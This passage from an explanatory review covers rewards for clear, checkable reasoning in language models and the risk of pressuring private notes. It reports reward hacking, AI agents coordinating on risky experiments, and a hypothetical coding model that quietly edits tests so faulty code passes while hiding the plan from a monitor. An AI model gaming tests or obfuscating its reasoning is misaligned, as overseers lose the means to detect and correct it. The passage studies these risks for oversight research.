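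They had good reason to look for wasted steps. They had DeepSeek-R1 inspect solutions to 500 competition problems, and it found ineffective steps in 279 of one small model's solutions and 312 of another's. But this reward gives no credit for a careful check of an answer the model already gets right every time, even if the check would save a reader some work. A model could also change where the cuts fall by using fewer of the chosen words. Like other rewards based on success rates, this one can also give credit for an invalid step.

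### Private working and the presented argument

Many reasoning models write long private notes before writing the text users see. Developers have to decide whether to reward clear writing in the notes as well as in the final text.

Researchers have good reasons to want readable notes. Puduppully and colleagues describe how researchers use traces to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research read the traces of a large group of AI agents and reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments. If rewarding a model for its answers makes its notes unintelligible, investigators lose this evidence, though a penalty for unreadable notes might preserve it.

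Kirchner and colleagues warn against putting any such pressure on the notes, because it could reduce accuracy and encourage a model to hide its intentions. Suppose a coding model writes in its notes that it will edit the tests so that its faulty program passes. If a monitor penalises that remark, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the tests alone or by no longer mentioning the plan. If it edits the tests without saying so, it still gets the reward for passing them, so training can remove the evidence of the behaviour without stopping it.

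Puduppully and colleagues cite research on this worry. Bowen Baker and colleagues named it in the title of a 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. In 2026 Reilly Haskins, Bilal Chughtai and Joshua Engels reported that training models on documents about monitoring is enough to make them obfuscate their reasoning. Other researchers have found that traces can omit factors that influenced the answer, so readable notes may be incomplete.

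In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues reported the more hopeful result that models struggle to evade monitors when they need written reasoning to do the task. This result also gives developers a reason to be careful with length penalties. Li and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both apply their rewards to the private notes. Neither method penalises a model for what it admits, but a model that learns to do the same task with less writing may leave a monitor less to read. None of these researchers measured that effect.

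The case is stronger for rewarding checkability only in the presented argument, and not in the model's notes. The reader gets a text written for checking, and the model has no direct incentive to make its notes look harmless. Kim and Lee's design separates the notes from the argument especially well, because it fixes the solver before training the translator. In the original game, one model writes a single text that serves as both notes and explanation, so every reward affects both.

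Answer rewards can still affect the notes under this arrangement, so the notes may become hard to read without anyone intending it. Developers can watch for this by testing whether the notes are valid on tasks that a program can check, including tasks harder than those in training. The harder tasks matter because invalid working can be much more common on them. Puduppully and colleagues' model had no incentive in training to hide anything, but the share of its correct answers with invalid working rose from 0.5% on the longest problems it had trained on to 31.6% on problems with eight more operations.
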